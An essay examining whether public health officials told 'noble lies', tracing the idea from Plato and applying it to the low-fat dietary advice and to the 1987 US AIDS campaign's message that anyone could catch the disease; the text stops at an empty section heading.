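# Noble lies in public health messaging and what they cost in trust

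## What a noble lie is, and how it differs from simplifying or being wrong

A noble lie is a statement that someone makes for the good of the people who hear it, while believing it is false or expecting it to mislead them. Early in 2020, American health officials told the public that it did not need face masks. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease scientist, later acknowledged that the advice was mainly to protect the supply for health workers. In *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, Brown and de Barra (2023) suggest that this was a noble lie, though the label fits only if the officials thought at the time that masks would help ordinary people.

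People use "noble lie" loosely for an outright falsehood, a slogan that rounds off a number, or advice that scientists sincerely gave and later withdrew. These differences matter because an agency that lied is accountable for different things than one that got the science wrong.

### Plato's myth of the metals

The idea comes from Plato's *The Republic*, in which Socrates designs an ideal city with three classes: rulers, the soldiers or "auxiliaries" who support them, and the farmers and craftsmen. Socrates argues that a lie is useful to people only in the way a drug is, and that a city should leave drugs to physicians. So only the rulers may lie, to enemies or to their own citizens, "for the public good". He says a private person who lies to the rulers does something worse than a patient who misleads his doctor about his illness.

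Later in the same book Socrates, visibly embarrassed, proposes the lie itself. The citizens will hear that their upbringing was a dream, and that they were really growing underground with their weapons until the earth, their mother, sent them up. They must therefore defend the land and treat one another as brothers. They will also hear that the god who made them put gold in those fit to rule, silver in the auxiliaries, and brass and iron in the farmers and craftsmen. Children usually have the same metal as their parents, but not always. If a golden parent has a child of iron, the rulers must send that child down to the farmers without pity, and they must promote a farmer's child who has gold in him, because an oracle foretells the city's ruin under a guardian of brass or iron. Socrates's companion Glaucon says the present generation would not believe this, but their sons and later generations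 might.

The phrase "noble lie" is partly a product of translation. The Greek adjective, *gennaion*, means "well-born", as Rowett (2015) points out in *Why the Philosopher Kings will believe the Noble Lie*, and the noun, *pseudos*, means something false, which need not be a lie. *The Noble Lie* (2007), a chapter in the Cambridge Companion to the dialogue, gives two further senses of the adjective, which could mean noble because of the lie's civic purpose or simply grand, as in "grand larceny". The civic purpose is plain from the text, since Socrates thinks that believing the story would make people care more for the city and for each other.

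Barney (2022), in *The Ethics and Politics of the 'Noble Lie'*, argues that Plato's lie guards against nepotism among the rulers, whereas many readers have pictured wise rulers fooling the masses into obedience. Socrates hopes to persuade the rulers first, and the god's one command in the myth requires them to sort children by ability, with no exception for their own. Rowett goes further and reads the story as a metaphor whose truth the philosopher-rulers come to see.

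In modern usage, a noble lie is still well intended, but the health officials who tell it don't share the public's belief in it. The modern sense is still connected to Plato's, because Barney groups the myth with the lies that Plato compares to a drug, the kind one tells a friend who from madness or folly is about to do something bad. Officials who hold back a fact because they expect people to panic or misuse it are treating the public like that friend. Their claims are also easier to check than the myth. Nobody could check, generations later, whether the city's founders really grew underground, but new evidence can contradict a claim about a vaccine within months.

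### From lying to being wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person, believing it false, with the intention that the other person believe it true. The definition depends on what the speaker believes, so a true statement can be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He is sure the comrade is not there, but the comrade turns out to be. An official who repeats a falsehood in good faith has not lied, because the official believes it. An official who keeps silent, or who says only true things in order to mislead, has not lied either, although some philosophers prefer a wider definition that would include both.

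That leaves a good deal of ground between lying and being wrong. Roughly, it runs like this:

| Practice | What the speaker does | Health example |
|---|---|---|
| Outright lie | States something they believe false | Polio campaigners told parents that the oral vaccine could not cause polio, while tracking the cases it caused |
| Misleading with true statements | Picks facts that leave a false impression | Mammography cuts the risk of dying of breast cancer "by 25%", which means one death fewer per 1,000 women |
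| Exaggeration | Claims more, or more firmly, than the evidence allows | The World Health Organization (WHO) stated that breastfeeding improves IQ |
| Omission | Keeps back a fact that bears on the decision | Philippine officials did not tell parents that a dengue vaccine might harm children who had never had dengue |
| Simplification | Drops detail to make advice usable | "5 A Day" for fruit and vegetables |
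| Honest error | Says what they believe, and is wrong | Officials expected vaccination against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus, to lead to more unprotected sex |

The polio case comes from Sandman (2021), in *Public Health Messaging that Aims to Persuade the Audience*. Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, thinks that health officials "mislead without lying if they can", and that the polio campaigners lied because a parent's direct question left them no subtler option. They favoured the oral vaccine in developing countries because it was cheap, easy to give, and spread through children's faeces to others the campaign had missed. Very occasionally it also gave a child polio. Sandman advised them to admit this, but they replied that many parents would overreact to a rare harm and refuse the vaccine, and that the disease might then spread around the world again.

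Philosophers call misleading people with true statements paltering. The mammography figures fit a fall from 4 deaths per 1,000 women to 3. The *relative* reduction is the fall as a share of the starting risk, (4 − 3) ÷ 4 = 25%. The *absolute* reduction is the change in the risk itself, 1 in 1,000. Both figures are correct, but a woman who hears only the relative one cannot tell how much she stands to gain. Brown and de Barra describe a more misleading version, in which a communicator gives the benefit in relative terms, which makes it look large, and the harm in absolute terms, which makes it look tiny. For example, the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that issues screening guidance, reported that sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel, cut the risk of death by 59% and perforated the bowel in about 1 of every 1,000 to 10,000 patients.

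This does not show that anyone meant to deceive, which paltering requires. Brown and de Barra note that articles in leading medical journals mix the two formats about a third of the time, so a writer at a health agency may just be copying the literature. "Strategic shading" is broader than paltering and means choosing, omitting or stressing true facts so that the audience forms the belief the speaker wants. It becomes a noble lie when a well-meaning speaker expects the audience to end up believing something the speaker does not.

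Exaggeration is hard to classify because people who exaggerate often half believe what they say. One example is the claim that breastfeeding raises children's IQ. Mothers who breastfeed differ from those who do not in income and intelligence, and some of the better-designed studies, which try to remove those differences, found no effect on IQ. Brown and de Barra use the term "wishful speaking" for making a claim on too little evidence because of the good that will come if others believe it. The speaker may have come to believe it too.

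In the dengue case, officials left out a risk that experts suspected but had not yet proved. A second bout of dengue tends to be more severe than the first, and in a child who has never had the disease, the vaccine, Dengvaxia, acts like a first bout. Officials therefore aimed the campaign at children old enough that most had already had dengue, and did not tell parents about the risk to the others. Uncertainty makes this kind of omission easier to hide. In April 2020 the WHO announced that there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered from Covid were protected from catching it again. A reader could take this to mean that scientists had looked for immunity and failed to find it, or that they had not yet looked.

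A reasonable working test seems to be that officials can leave out a detail if knowing it would not change what a sensible listener decides. The 5 A Day slogan conceals the lack of any threshold at five portions. Working from the same WHO report, Canada settled on seven to eight portions for women and nine to ten for men, and Singapore on two of fruit and two of vegetables. But the slogan's designers do believe its broader message, that people should eat plenty of fruit and vegetables. *The principle of stewardship truthful communication for the restoration of trust* asks officials to filter technical detail to suit the audience while still disclosing uncertainties, trade-offs and limitations. By the working test, officials can omit Singapore's portion numbers but should disclose the dengue vaccine's risk to a child who has never had dengue.

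Even careful writers blur the line between lying and error. In *Public Health Officials Should Almost Always Tell the Truth*, the philosopher Director presents appeals to "risk compensation", the theory that people who feel protected take more risks, as a tool that involves lying to the public. Officials have applied the theory to cycle helmets and HPV vaccination, and reviews found no rise in risky behaviour in either case. But unless the officials doubted the theory themselves, they were wrong rather than lying.

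### Four questions for every case

Placing a message on this scale requires knowing what officials believed, what they said, why they said it, and how the public found out.

A liar, unlike someone who is mistaken, doesn't believe the claim, and belief is the hardest of the four to establish. Memos, minutes and later admissions are better evidence of it than public statements, which help little. A gap between the evidence and the claim is suggestive, as Brown and de Barra put it, but not conclusive. An institution's beliefs are also harder to establish than a person's.

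The exact words and the speaker also matter. Sandman describes senior officials who deliberately word a sentence so that it is true but misleading. Local health officers, doctors and journalists take it at face value, paraphrase it, and end up saying something false. The senior official has paltered, but the family doctor, who may be the only person the patient hears from, has made an honest error.

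Whether a lie has any claim to be noble depends on its motive. In Philadelphia in 1918, the city's health chief, Wilmer Krusen, let a parade for war bonds go ahead while influenza was spreading. Director, drawing on the historian John Barry, reports that Krusen feared restrictions would cause panic and interfere with the war effort. Meanwhile, national health leaders were describing the disease as ordinary influenza by another name. Sparing people panic was arguably for their own good, but keeping up the war effort was for the good of others, or at least for a good other than the crowd's health.

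A deception that stays hidden may do an agency no harm. Sandman concedes that the polio denials never came out in a very damaging way and seem to have done more good than harm. In the Philippines, by contrast, prosecutors filed manslaughter charges against health officials once the risk of the dengue vaccine became public, and campaigns against measles and malaria suffered along with the dengue programme.

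### Trust, trustworthiness and compliance

Critics usually charge that noble lies destroy trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. In public health, trust is people's willingness to rely on an agency's word, and trustworthiness is whether the agency deserves that reliance. A parent can have excellent reasons to trust a campaigner who is lying to her. The American Public Health Association's ethical principles, quoted in *Truth Telling about Tobacco and Nicotine*, list truth telling, transparency and accountability among the actions that build trust, but an agency can do all of these and still be disbelieved.

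Compliance, meaning whether people do what the message asks, is also different from trust. It can rise while trust falls, as when an employer requires a vaccine that the staff have come to doubt. It can also stay low where trust is high, as with the many smokers who believe the health warnings on the packet and still smoke.

Director argues against lying on the grounds that when officials lie, trust falls, compliance falls, and more people die. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. Director cites research finding that people who trust health agencies are more likely to follow their advice, but these people may also differ from others in politics, schooling or past experience of doctors, any of which could explain both their trust and their behaviour. Sandman agrees with Director's conclusion but says the belief that dishonesty backfires is arguably "grounded more in ideology than in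 evidence".

Surveys alone cannot show how much a noble lie reduces trust. Suppose that 70% of people say they trust an agency in January and 55% say so in December, and that in between the agency admitted to misleading the public. An election, a wave of deaths and a general souring on government in the same months could explain part of the 15-point fall. Researchers therefore need to estimate how far trust would have fallen without the admission. If trust fell 15 points among people who heard about the admission and 12 points among similar people who did not, the admission accounts for about 3 points.

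Even that calculation depends on the people compared being similar, and people who follow the news closely differ from people who don't. Researchers address this problem by using natural experiments, which are events outside their control that happen to reach some people and not others, or by assigning messages at random. Random assignment gives a clearer answer but usually to a narrower question, because no ethics board would let researchers deceive a whole country about a vaccine and then admit it.

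## Dietary fat: the advice to eat less of all fat

From the late 1970s, American officials and heart charities urged the whole country to eat less fat. Most of the research behind this advice concerned saturated fat, which is plentiful in red meat and dairy products. Nutritionists already had good evidence that polyunsaturated fat, found in vegetable oils and fish, lowered cholesterol. The evidence points more to scientists overrating their findings, and then leaving out the distinction between kinds of fat because they thought the public would find it too hard, than to a lie, as some critics now call the campaign.

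### From saturated fat to all fat

By the 1940s coronary heart disease was the leading cause of death among Americans, and researchers looked for causes that people could change. Ancel Keys's Seven Countries study and others found more heart disease where people ate more saturated fat and cholesterol. Controlled feeding studies, in which volunteers ate prescribed meals for several weeks, then showed that saturated fat raised blood cholesterol and polyunsaturated fat lowered it. Two Harvard epidemiologists, Walter Willett and Meir Stampfer, recount this history in Scientific American's *Rebuilding the Food Pyramid* and recall that the advice of the 1960s and 1970s was to replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat.

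Early advice was also cautious. In 1961 the American Heart Association (AHA) suggested that people at high risk eat less fat and replace much of their butter and fatty meat with vegetable oil. It added that there was "as yet no final proof" that this would prevent heart attacks or strokes. In *How the Ideology of Low Fat Conquered America*, the historian La Berge (2008) calls this a modest proposal.

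In 1977 a Senate committee under George McGovern extended the advice to everybody. The committee had started work on hunger in 1968, but over nine years of hearings its members became convinced that Americans ate too much, and too much of the wrong foods. In their report, *Dietary Goals for the United States*, they advised the public to get about 30% of its calories from fat instead of 40%, and more from carbohydrate. Scientists and food producers objected that the link between diet and heart disease was unproven. The committee issued a revised version within the year, mainly, according to La Berge, under pressure from the food industry. The revision replaced "Reduce meat consumption" with a suggestion to choose meats and fish "that will reduce saturated fat". This change does not count as a noble lie, because it helped producers.

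The first *Dietary Guidelines for Americans* followed in 1980, and the departments of agriculture (USDA) and health have issued a new edition every five years since. The 1980 edition told readers to avoid too much fat, saturated fat and cholesterol, so its warning covered all fat, not only saturated fat.

In 1984 an expert panel at a National Institutes of Health conference on cholesterol recommended a diet with about 30% of calories from fat for everyone except babies, and estimated that it could lower cholesterol by 10 to 15%. A drug trial that year had found that each 1% fall in cholesterol came with 2% fewer heart attacks in middle-aged men. Together, these figures imply that the diet would prevent 20 to 30% of heart attacks. But no large trial had tested whether a low-fat diet prevented heart attacks, because researchers had abandoned a proposed one for lack of money and because of problems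 with its method. The trials of cholesterol reduction had also left out women and old people.

Some scientists, including Edward Ahrens in *The Lancet* in 1985, questioned whether the diet-heart question had been settled. Public statements were much more confident. *The Soft Science of Dietary Fat*, by the journalist Taubes (2001), recounts that the president of the American Heart Association (AHA) told *Time* magazine that if everyone followed the advice, atherosclerosis, the clogging of the arteries, would be "conquered" by 2000. The AHA had been far more cautious in 1961, and in the meantime nobody had shown that the diet prevented heart attacks.

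In 1992 the USDA illustrated the advice with its food pyramid. The pyramid put bread, cereal, rice and pasta at the base, with six to eleven servings a day, and all fats and oils at the tip, for people to use sparingly. It grouped fish and nuts with red meat.

### Why nutritionists chose the simple message

Willett and Stampfer write that many nutritionists decided it would be too difficult to teach the public about different fats and settled on the message "Fat is bad". The USDA's rationale was that saturated fat made up about 40% of the fat Americans ate, so people who ate less fat would also eat less saturated fat.

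People who followed the advice to eat less of all fat would also cut unsaturated fats, which feeding studies had found harmless or helpful. Suppose someone goes from 40% of calories as fat to 30%, cuts every fat in proportion, and replaces the lost calories with carbohydrate. Of the ten points they give up, four are saturated fat and six are unsaturated. By the early 1990s, feeding studies had shown how these replacements affect the two main carriers of cholesterol in the blood, LDL ("bad" cholesterol) and HDL ("good" cholesterol). When carbohydrate replaces saturated fat, both fall and the ratio between them stays about the same. When it replaces unsaturated fat, LDL rises and HDL falls, which is worse for the heart.

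Willett told PBS that the message about replacing saturated fat disappeared in the mid-1980s, "perhaps partly" because some nutritionists found it too complicated to talk about types of fat. He was a critic recalling his colleagues' motives, and he was not certain of them. Jeanne Goldberg of Tufts University, who led the study behind the pyramid's release, defended the pyramid to PBS, saying it began as a graphic to explain a booklet that set out the specifics. By her account, anyone who read the booklet could find the detail, but presumably far more people saw the picture.

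Simplicity wasn't the only reason for nutritionists to advise cutting total fat. Fat also has nine calories per gram, compared with four for protein or carbohydrate. *A healthy approach to dietary fats* gives this as one of two reasons for the old advice, along with the wish to reduce saturated fat. The calorie argument seemed more pressing after 1983, when researchers on the Framingham heart study reported that obesity was an independent risk factor for heart disease. A nutritionist who thought all fat was fattening could sincerely advise people to eat less of it.

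The public took the advice further than intended. The carbohydrate recommended in the 1977 goals was meant to come from whole grains, fruit and vegetables, according to MPR News' *Why we got fatter during the fat-free boom* (2014), but Americans heard that fat was bad and carbohydrates were good. Food companies replaced the fat in biscuits and snacks with sugar, often without reducing the calories. The AHA sold the right to print its heart-healthy seal on packets, and by 1997 the seal was on more than 600 products, including Frosted Flakes and low-fat Pop-Tarts. In 2014, Americans were still more likely to avoid fat than carbohydrates, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Gallup* (2014).

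### The Women's Health Initiative trial

The US government eventually paid for a direct test. Between 1993 and 2005, researchers at 40 American centres followed 48,835 postmenopausal women aged 50 to 79. They randomly assigned 19,541 to a low-fat diet and left the other 29,294 to eat as usual. The diet group attended coaching sessions on getting only 20% of their calories from fat and eating more fruit, vegetables and grains. The trial was mainly meant to test whether the diet prevented breast and colorectal cancer, but the researchers also tracked heart disease.

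After an average of 8.1 years, the diet had made almost no difference to rates of cardiovascular disease. *Low-Fat Dietary Pattern and Risk of Cardiovascular Disease* (Howard, Van Horn and colleagues, 2006) reported hazard ratios, which compare how often something happens in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. The ratio was 0.97 for coronary heart disease, 1.02 for stroke and 0.98 for cardiovascular disease as a whole. None of these differed from 1 by more than chance could explain, and a 3% reduction in coronary heart disease is far smaller than the 20 to 30% that the 1984 arithmetic implied.

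The cancer results were little better. *Low-fat dietary pattern and risk of invasive breast cancer* (2006) reported a rate about 9% lower in the diet group, a difference that chance could just about explain. According to Newswise's *Low-Fat Diet Has Little Effect on Reducing Risk of Breast Cancer* (2006), the trial's researchers concluded that people who change their diet this way in middle age or later can't expect a lower risk of colorectal cancer over that length of time.

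The trial is strong evidence against the simple message but provides little evidence about the older, more precise one. Howard and colleagues found that by the sixth year the diet group was getting about 8 points less of its energy from fat than the comparison group. Only about 3 of those points were saturated fat, and the rest were mostly unsaturated, much as one would expect from the USDA's own 40% figure. The women followed the pyramid's advice, though they fell well short of the 20% target, and the trial did not test swapping butter for oil. Willett and Stampfer say that the trials of that swap, which were smaller and mostly involved people who already had heart disease, support replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, but not with carbohydrate.

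Critics also blame the low-fat advice for obesity, which rose over the same decades. The trial is evidence against the simplest version of this claim. *Low-fat dietary pattern and weight change over 7 years* (2006) reports that women in the diet group lost about 2 kg in the first year and still weighed slightly less than the other women after seven and a half years. But they had coaching and ate more vegetables, while the public ate products such as low-fat biscuits. In *Did the US Dietary Guidelines Cause the Obesity Epidemic*, the obesity researcher Guyenet disputes the critics' claim but accepts that low-fat diets, as people typically follow them, have largely failed to deliver what their promoters promised.

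### The retreat, and the guidelines of 2026

Officials withdrew the advice in stages. The 2005 edition of the guidelines replaced the 30% ceiling with a range of 20 to 35%. The 2015 edition dropped the limit on total fat from its recommendations but kept one on saturated fat, at 10% of calories. Federal advice then roughly matched what feeding studies had found in the 1960s.

The January 2026 edition took a different tone. Its website, USDA and HHS's *America's New Dietary Guidelines*, shows the 1992 pyramid with the words "For decades we've been misled". The departments do not say who misled the public or whether it was deliberate. They blame guidance that "prioritized highly processed food", but that does not quite describe the pyramid, which put bread and pasta at its base without distinguishing refined grains from whole ones.

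Carol Kirkpatrick, the dietitian whom Halpern (2026) interviewed in *What the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines Mean for Heart Health*, said that the core messages about vegetables, fruit, whole grains, added sugar and salt in the 2025-2030 guidelines carry over from earlier editions, but the emphasis has changed. There is more on protein, and more encouragement to eat beef and whole milk. In *PCRM sues government to cancel the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines*, the nutritionist Nestle (2026) praises the advice to eat real food but objects that the guidelines tell people to eat more sources of saturated fat while still limiting it to 10% of calories. On a diet of 2,000 calories a day, the limit is about 22 grams, and three cups of whole milk contain about 14, so people who follow the pictures in the guidelines could easily exceed it.

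In August 2026 the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, a group that promotes plant-based diets, sued to have the guidelines withdrawn. The group alleges that beef and dairy insiders illegally shaped the recommendations (Zimmerman, 2026, *Trump admin's dietary guidelines face lawsuit from doctors' group*). Producers had also fought over the wording about meat in 1977.

The public mostly likes the new advice. *One Year In* (2026), a joint report from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and its partner, the de Beaumont Foundation, describes a survey of a representative sample of 2,205 American adults in March and April 2026, with a margin of error of 2 points. The figures by party come from the school's announcement of the results, *Poll* (2026).

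| Share who support | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changes overall | 60% | 83% | 37% |
| Avoiding or sharply limiting sugar and highly processed food | 90% | 94% | 89% |
| Eating more protein | 85% | 92% | 79% |
| Eating more beef and whole milk | 62% | 80% | 44% |

The parties are 5 points apart on the advice about sugar and 46 points apart on the package that contains it. Many people were probably judging the administration when they judged the package, in a year when trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention fell from 77% to 50%. The poll is therefore weak evidence of how the reversal itself affected trust in nutrition advice.

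### Was it a lie?

Taubes made the accusation most bluntly in the title of a 2002 *New York Times Magazine* article, "What If It's All Been a Big Fat Lie?" His earlier article makes the narrower case that fifty years of research, costing hundreds of millions of dollars, had failed to prove that a low-fat diet helps people live longer, and that official advice ran ahead of the evidence. The journalist Nina Teicholz took the argument further in *The Big Fat Surprise*, after nearly a decade of reading studies and interviewing surviving scientists and officials. Yet even her admiring reviewer, in Washington Monthly's *Meat Puppets* (2015), writes that the government and official nutritionists "blew the call on fat", which describes a mistake rather than a lie.

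La Berge also describes believers rather than liars. In her account, doctors, officials, journalists and food companies came to share a conviction that low fat was good for everyone, and they dismissed the sceptics. She calls this conviction an ideology. People committed to an ideology overstate what they know, as the AHA's president did in 1984, but they believe what they say. To show that the officials lied, a critic would need a memo or a later admission that they privately doubted the diet worked. Taubes's list of failed studies and the weakness of the evidence in 1984 don't show that they had such doubts.

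The pyramid is harder to excuse, because by 1992 the evidence on unsaturated fats was not in doubt. In 1989 the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that the type of fat mattered for heart disease and the percentage of calories from total fat did not. Someone who cooked with olive oil and ate nuts therefore had no reason to switch to white bread, but the pyramid's advice was to do so. If its designers knew this and expected people to believe that all fat was bad, they were distorting the truth for the public's benefit, which comes close to a noble lie. If they thought that cutting total fat would keep people slim and also help the heart somewhat, they were simplifying a sincere but mistaken belief. Goldberg's defence and the calorie argument both fit the second reading, while Willett's recollection fits the first, at least for some nutritionists. The second seems more likely overall,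 and the blame then lies in how long the advice lasted after the evidence stopped supporting it.

### Whether contradictory advice puts people off

People over sixty have heard officials say that fat is bad, then that only some fat is bad, then that beef and whole milk are good. In *Why would I need more?*, a British study of attitudes to protein, older people in focus groups linked their mistrust to such changes in advice. A 75-year-old woman described being told that a food was good for her: "And then a year later, this is going to kill you."

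Researchers call the reaction nutrition backlash, meaning negative beliefs about nutrition research and recommendations. They measure it by asking how much people agree with statements such as "Dietary recommendations should be taken with a grain of salt". They worry that backlash spreads to advice that nobody disputes, such as eating vegetables.

The pattern appears in surveys, though weakly. Vijaykumar, McNeill and Simpson (2021), in *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers*, questioned 676 people in Britain, of whom about 83% had come across conflicting advice in the past year. A one standard deviation increase in reported exposure to conflicting advice from doctors and other health professionals went with about a fifth of a standard deviation more backlash (a standardised coefficient of 0.19). Conflicting advice from friends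 and family went with slightly less backlash. People who showed more backlash ate less fruit and vegetables (−0.15). Multiplying the two coefficients gives a tiny indirect association, about −0.03, between conflicting professional advice and fruit and vegetable intake. The survey also took place at a single point in time, and people who are already fed up with nutritionists may be quicker to notice when they contradict each other.

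Experiments can rule that out. *Confusion and nutritional backlash from news media exposure to contradictory information* (2019) reports an experiment that recruited American adults online in February 2018 and analysed the answers of 901. Some read one article on the harms of low-carbohydrate diets and another on the harms of low-fat diets. Others read two articles against the same diet, two on the dangers of smoking and sunburn, or nothing.

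On a five-point scale, confusion averaged 3.15 among people who read the contradictory pair and 2.45 among those who read nothing. Backlash averaged 2.93 against 2.63, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Intentions to eat a low-fat diet were also lower, at 2.43 against 2.93. These are sizeable effects for two short articles, but contradiction does not seem to be the only cause. Two other groups read pairs of articles that both criticized the same diet, and they showed nearly as much backlash (2.80 and 2.88). Being told that familiar advice is wrong may be enough to cause backlash.

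In a later experiment, Rebekah Nagler of the University of Minnesota and colleagues showed some people conflicting health news and later showed them campaign advertisements for widely recommended health behaviours. According to Medical Xpress' *Prior exposure to conflicting health information reduces receptivity to recommended health behavior* (2021), those who had seen the conflicting news resisted the advertisements more and thought less of the behaviours, largely because of backlash against health research in general.

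*Cascade of confusion* (Jesch, 2023) reports a survey of 700 people in which those who said they saw more conflicting information were *more* inclined to follow health recommendations, perhaps because people who care about their health read more about it. In an experiment, also with 700 people, conflicting messages raised confusion and backlash, as in the earlier work, but only marginally lowered intentions to follow new recommendations. Across the studies, the effects on intentions were inconsistent and sometimes positive.

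Contradictory news reliably irritates people, at least while they are answering a questionnaire, but it is unclear whether it changes what they do. These experiments mostly used news stories about studies that disagreed. None tested how people react when an agency tells them for twenty years to avoid fat and then withdraws the advice. Readers who shrug off two conflicting headlines might react more strongly to that.

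## AIDS: the message that anyone could catch it

In October 1987 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency in charge of fighting infectious disease, launched an advertising campaign called America Responds to AIDS. More than 46,000 Americans had developed AIDS by then, most of them gay men or people who injected drugs. The campaign's theme was that anyone could catch the disease. That was true, but its officials knew that most viewers faced very little risk.

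The AIDS officials' beliefs are easier to establish than the nutritionists', because several officials later explained their reasons. On 1 May 1996 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation by Amanda Bennett and Anita Sharpe, now on the Pulitzer Prizes website with the rest of the paper's prize-winning AIDS coverage. The reporters obtained unpublished CDC research and interviewed people who had planned the campaign. The officials were recalling events from nine years earlier and may have tidied up their reasons, but they had little cause to invent motives that reflected badly on them.

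### Who was at risk in 1987

Officials had known for at least a year roughly which groups AIDS affected most. In June 1986 the Public Health Service, the CDC's parent body, gathered 85 experts to project the course of the epidemic. Its *Coolfont Report* (1986) forecast that gay and bisexual men would make up more than 70% of cases and people who injected drugs 25%, with some overlap. It projected that heterosexual cases would rise from 7% of the total in 1986 to just over 9% in 1991.

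While the agency was finishing the first advertisements, its staff reviewed blood surveys for HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. The survey figures come from the CDC's *Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection in the United States* (1987).

| Group | Share with HIV |
|---|---|
| Gay and bisexual men | 20–50% in most studies |
| People who injected drugs, New York City area and Puerto Rico | 50–65% |
| People who injected drugs, away from the East Coast | Mostly under 5% |
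| Heterosexual patients at sexual-health clinics with no other known risk | Generally 0–1.2% |
| All applicants for military service | 0.15% |
| Military applicants with no known risk | Under 0.02% |

Two researchers in San Francisco, Norman Hearst and Stephen Hulley, used such figures to estimate the odds of infection. They published their estimates in April 1988, though according to the Journal the work was nearly complete while the CDC was planning its campaign. They put the chance of infection from one act of sex without a condom at 1 in 5 million if the partner was untested and outside the high-risk groups (Tucson Weekly, 1991), and at 1 in 500 if the partner had the virus (TIME, *Medicine*). Together these odds imply that about 1 in 10,000 of the untested partners had HIV (500 ÷ 5,000,000), which fits the last row of the table.

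The same calculation for gay men gives a much higher risk. The Journal listed estimates of 5 to 30 infections per 1,000 acts of receptive anal sex with an infected partner. At the lowest estimate, and assuming that 20% of potential partners had the virus, one act with a new partner carried a risk of about 1 in 1,000, or 5,000 times the heterosexual figure. The men who took part in studies were probably at higher risk than gay men in general, but no plausible correction for this would eliminate the difference.

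The Journal slightly overstated its case. By its estimate, most heterosexuals were more likely to be struck by lightning in their lifetime than to catch HIV from having sex once, which compares a lifetime risk with the risk from a single act. Someone who had 1,000 such encounters, each with a different partner, would have run a risk of about 1 in 5,000.

### Why the CDC warned everybody

Walter Dowdle, a virologist who had helped create the CDC's AIDS office, first tried to warn the people at highest risk. Television networks refused to air announcements that recommended condoms. All federal AIDS material needed approval from the Reagan White House, which objected to condoms on moral grounds. One brochure sent there for review in 1986 was never released.

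In August 1987 Steve Rabin, an advertising executive working for the CDC, ran focus groups in half a dozen cities and found that most people thought of AIDS as somebody else's problem. In a Gallup poll that year, 25% of Americans thought employers should have the right to fire people with AIDS, and 43% saw the disease as a punishment for moral decline. Officials worried that patients would lose their jobs and homes, and doubted that heterosexuals would support spending on a disease they never expected to get. Dowdle told the Journal that as long as people saw AIDS as a disease of gay men or drug users, they gave it low priority. Gay and minority organisations disliked being linked so closely with the disease.

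Congress narrowed the choices further in the month the campaign began. According to the David Wojnarowicz Foundation, the Senate voted 94 to 2 for an amendment by Jesse Helms, a conservative from North Carolina, that required federally funded AIDS education to stress abstinence and barred it from promoting homosexuality or drug use. A Los Angeles Times editorial (1988) argued that the wording had already crippled work with the people at highest risk, because it did not distinguish promotion from education. The planners had settled on their theme before the vote, but Helms was already blocking campaigns aimed at gay men.

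CDC staff have also given a less political reason. Woods, Davis and Westover, in *America Responds To AIDS*, report that in testing, the phrase "risk groups" reinforced hostility towards those groups and falsely reassured everybody else, so the agency switched to "risk behaviors". Many men who had sex with men did not consider themselves gay, so a warning addressed to gay men would have missed them. These are good reasons to describe the risky behaviour plainly, but the first advertisements did not do that either.

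### What the advertisements left out

The 1987 television spots featured people with AIDS talking about themselves. One was the son of a rural Baptist minister, and his unscripted remark, "If I can get AIDS, anyone can," became the campaign's slogan. He was gay, which the spot did not mention. The early advertisements encouraged people to talk about AIDS with their families but gave no specific advice on avoiding infection.

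In spring 1988 the CDC mailed a brochure, *Understanding AIDS*, to every household. It explained the dangers of anal sex and shared needles, but it also carried a large photograph of a woman with the disease who called AIDS an "us" disease. The brochure did not mention that she had caught the virus from a shared needle. Davis explains in *Understanding AIDS*, which has the same title as the brochure, that the law ordering the mailing exempted it from clearance by the CDC's parent agencies. The exemption probably helps explain the brochure's franker text, and it suggests that political review caused some of the vagueness of 1987, though such review does not explain why the brochure left out how the woman was infected.

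Every statement in these advertisements was true. But the minister's son would alarm viewers only if they assumed he was outside the groups known to be at risk, and the film's editors knew he belonged to one. This strategic shading comes closer to a noble lie than anything in the low-fat campaign, because the speakers expected the audience to believe something they did not believe themselves. It is less clear whom they meant to benefit. Heterosexual viewers gained protection against a tiny risk, while people with AIDS stood to gain much more, in research money and kinder treatment.

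Journalists took the message further than the CDC did. The Wilson Quarterly's *Misreporting the AIDS Story* (1997) summarises a critique by the columnist David Boldt, who describes reporters covering a doubling of heterosexual cases without explaining that most of the increase came from a change in how the CDC classified cases.

### The British campaign

Britain started earlier, in March 1986, when the health secretary, Norman Fowler, ran newspaper advertisements. He then sent a leaflet to every home and ran a television commercial that showed a volcano, then a giant tombstone. The slogan was "Don't Die of Ignorance". Its designer later said the aim was to scare people into reading the leaflet.

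In Britain, the gap between this message and the pattern of infection was as wide as in America. By the end of October 1986 the country had recorded 548 cases of AIDS, roughly a tenth as many per person as America. Almost 90% were in gay or bisexual men and nearly 80% came from clinics in and around London, according to *AIDS Virus* (1986), a briefing from the Office of Health Economics.

However, the British government believed that millions of people could become infected, so its alarm seems to have been sincere. Its campaign was also more explicit than the American one. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, wanted to drop the section on risky sex because she thought it would harm teenagers, but a cabinet committee approved it as "a regrettable necessity". A second round of newspaper advertisements in 1986 warned against having many partners, "especially male partners", and advised drug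 users on reducing their risk. These advertisements told gay men how to protect themselves, which the American spots of 1987 did not.

It is hard to tell whether the British approach worked better. In surveys that Woods and colleagues cite, 25% of British respondents said they had used condoms in response to AIDS, compared with 23% of Americans and 20% of the French. Britain had less HIV than France or the United States by 1990, but it already had far fewer cases than the United States before Fowler's campaign began.

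### Money, tests and stigma

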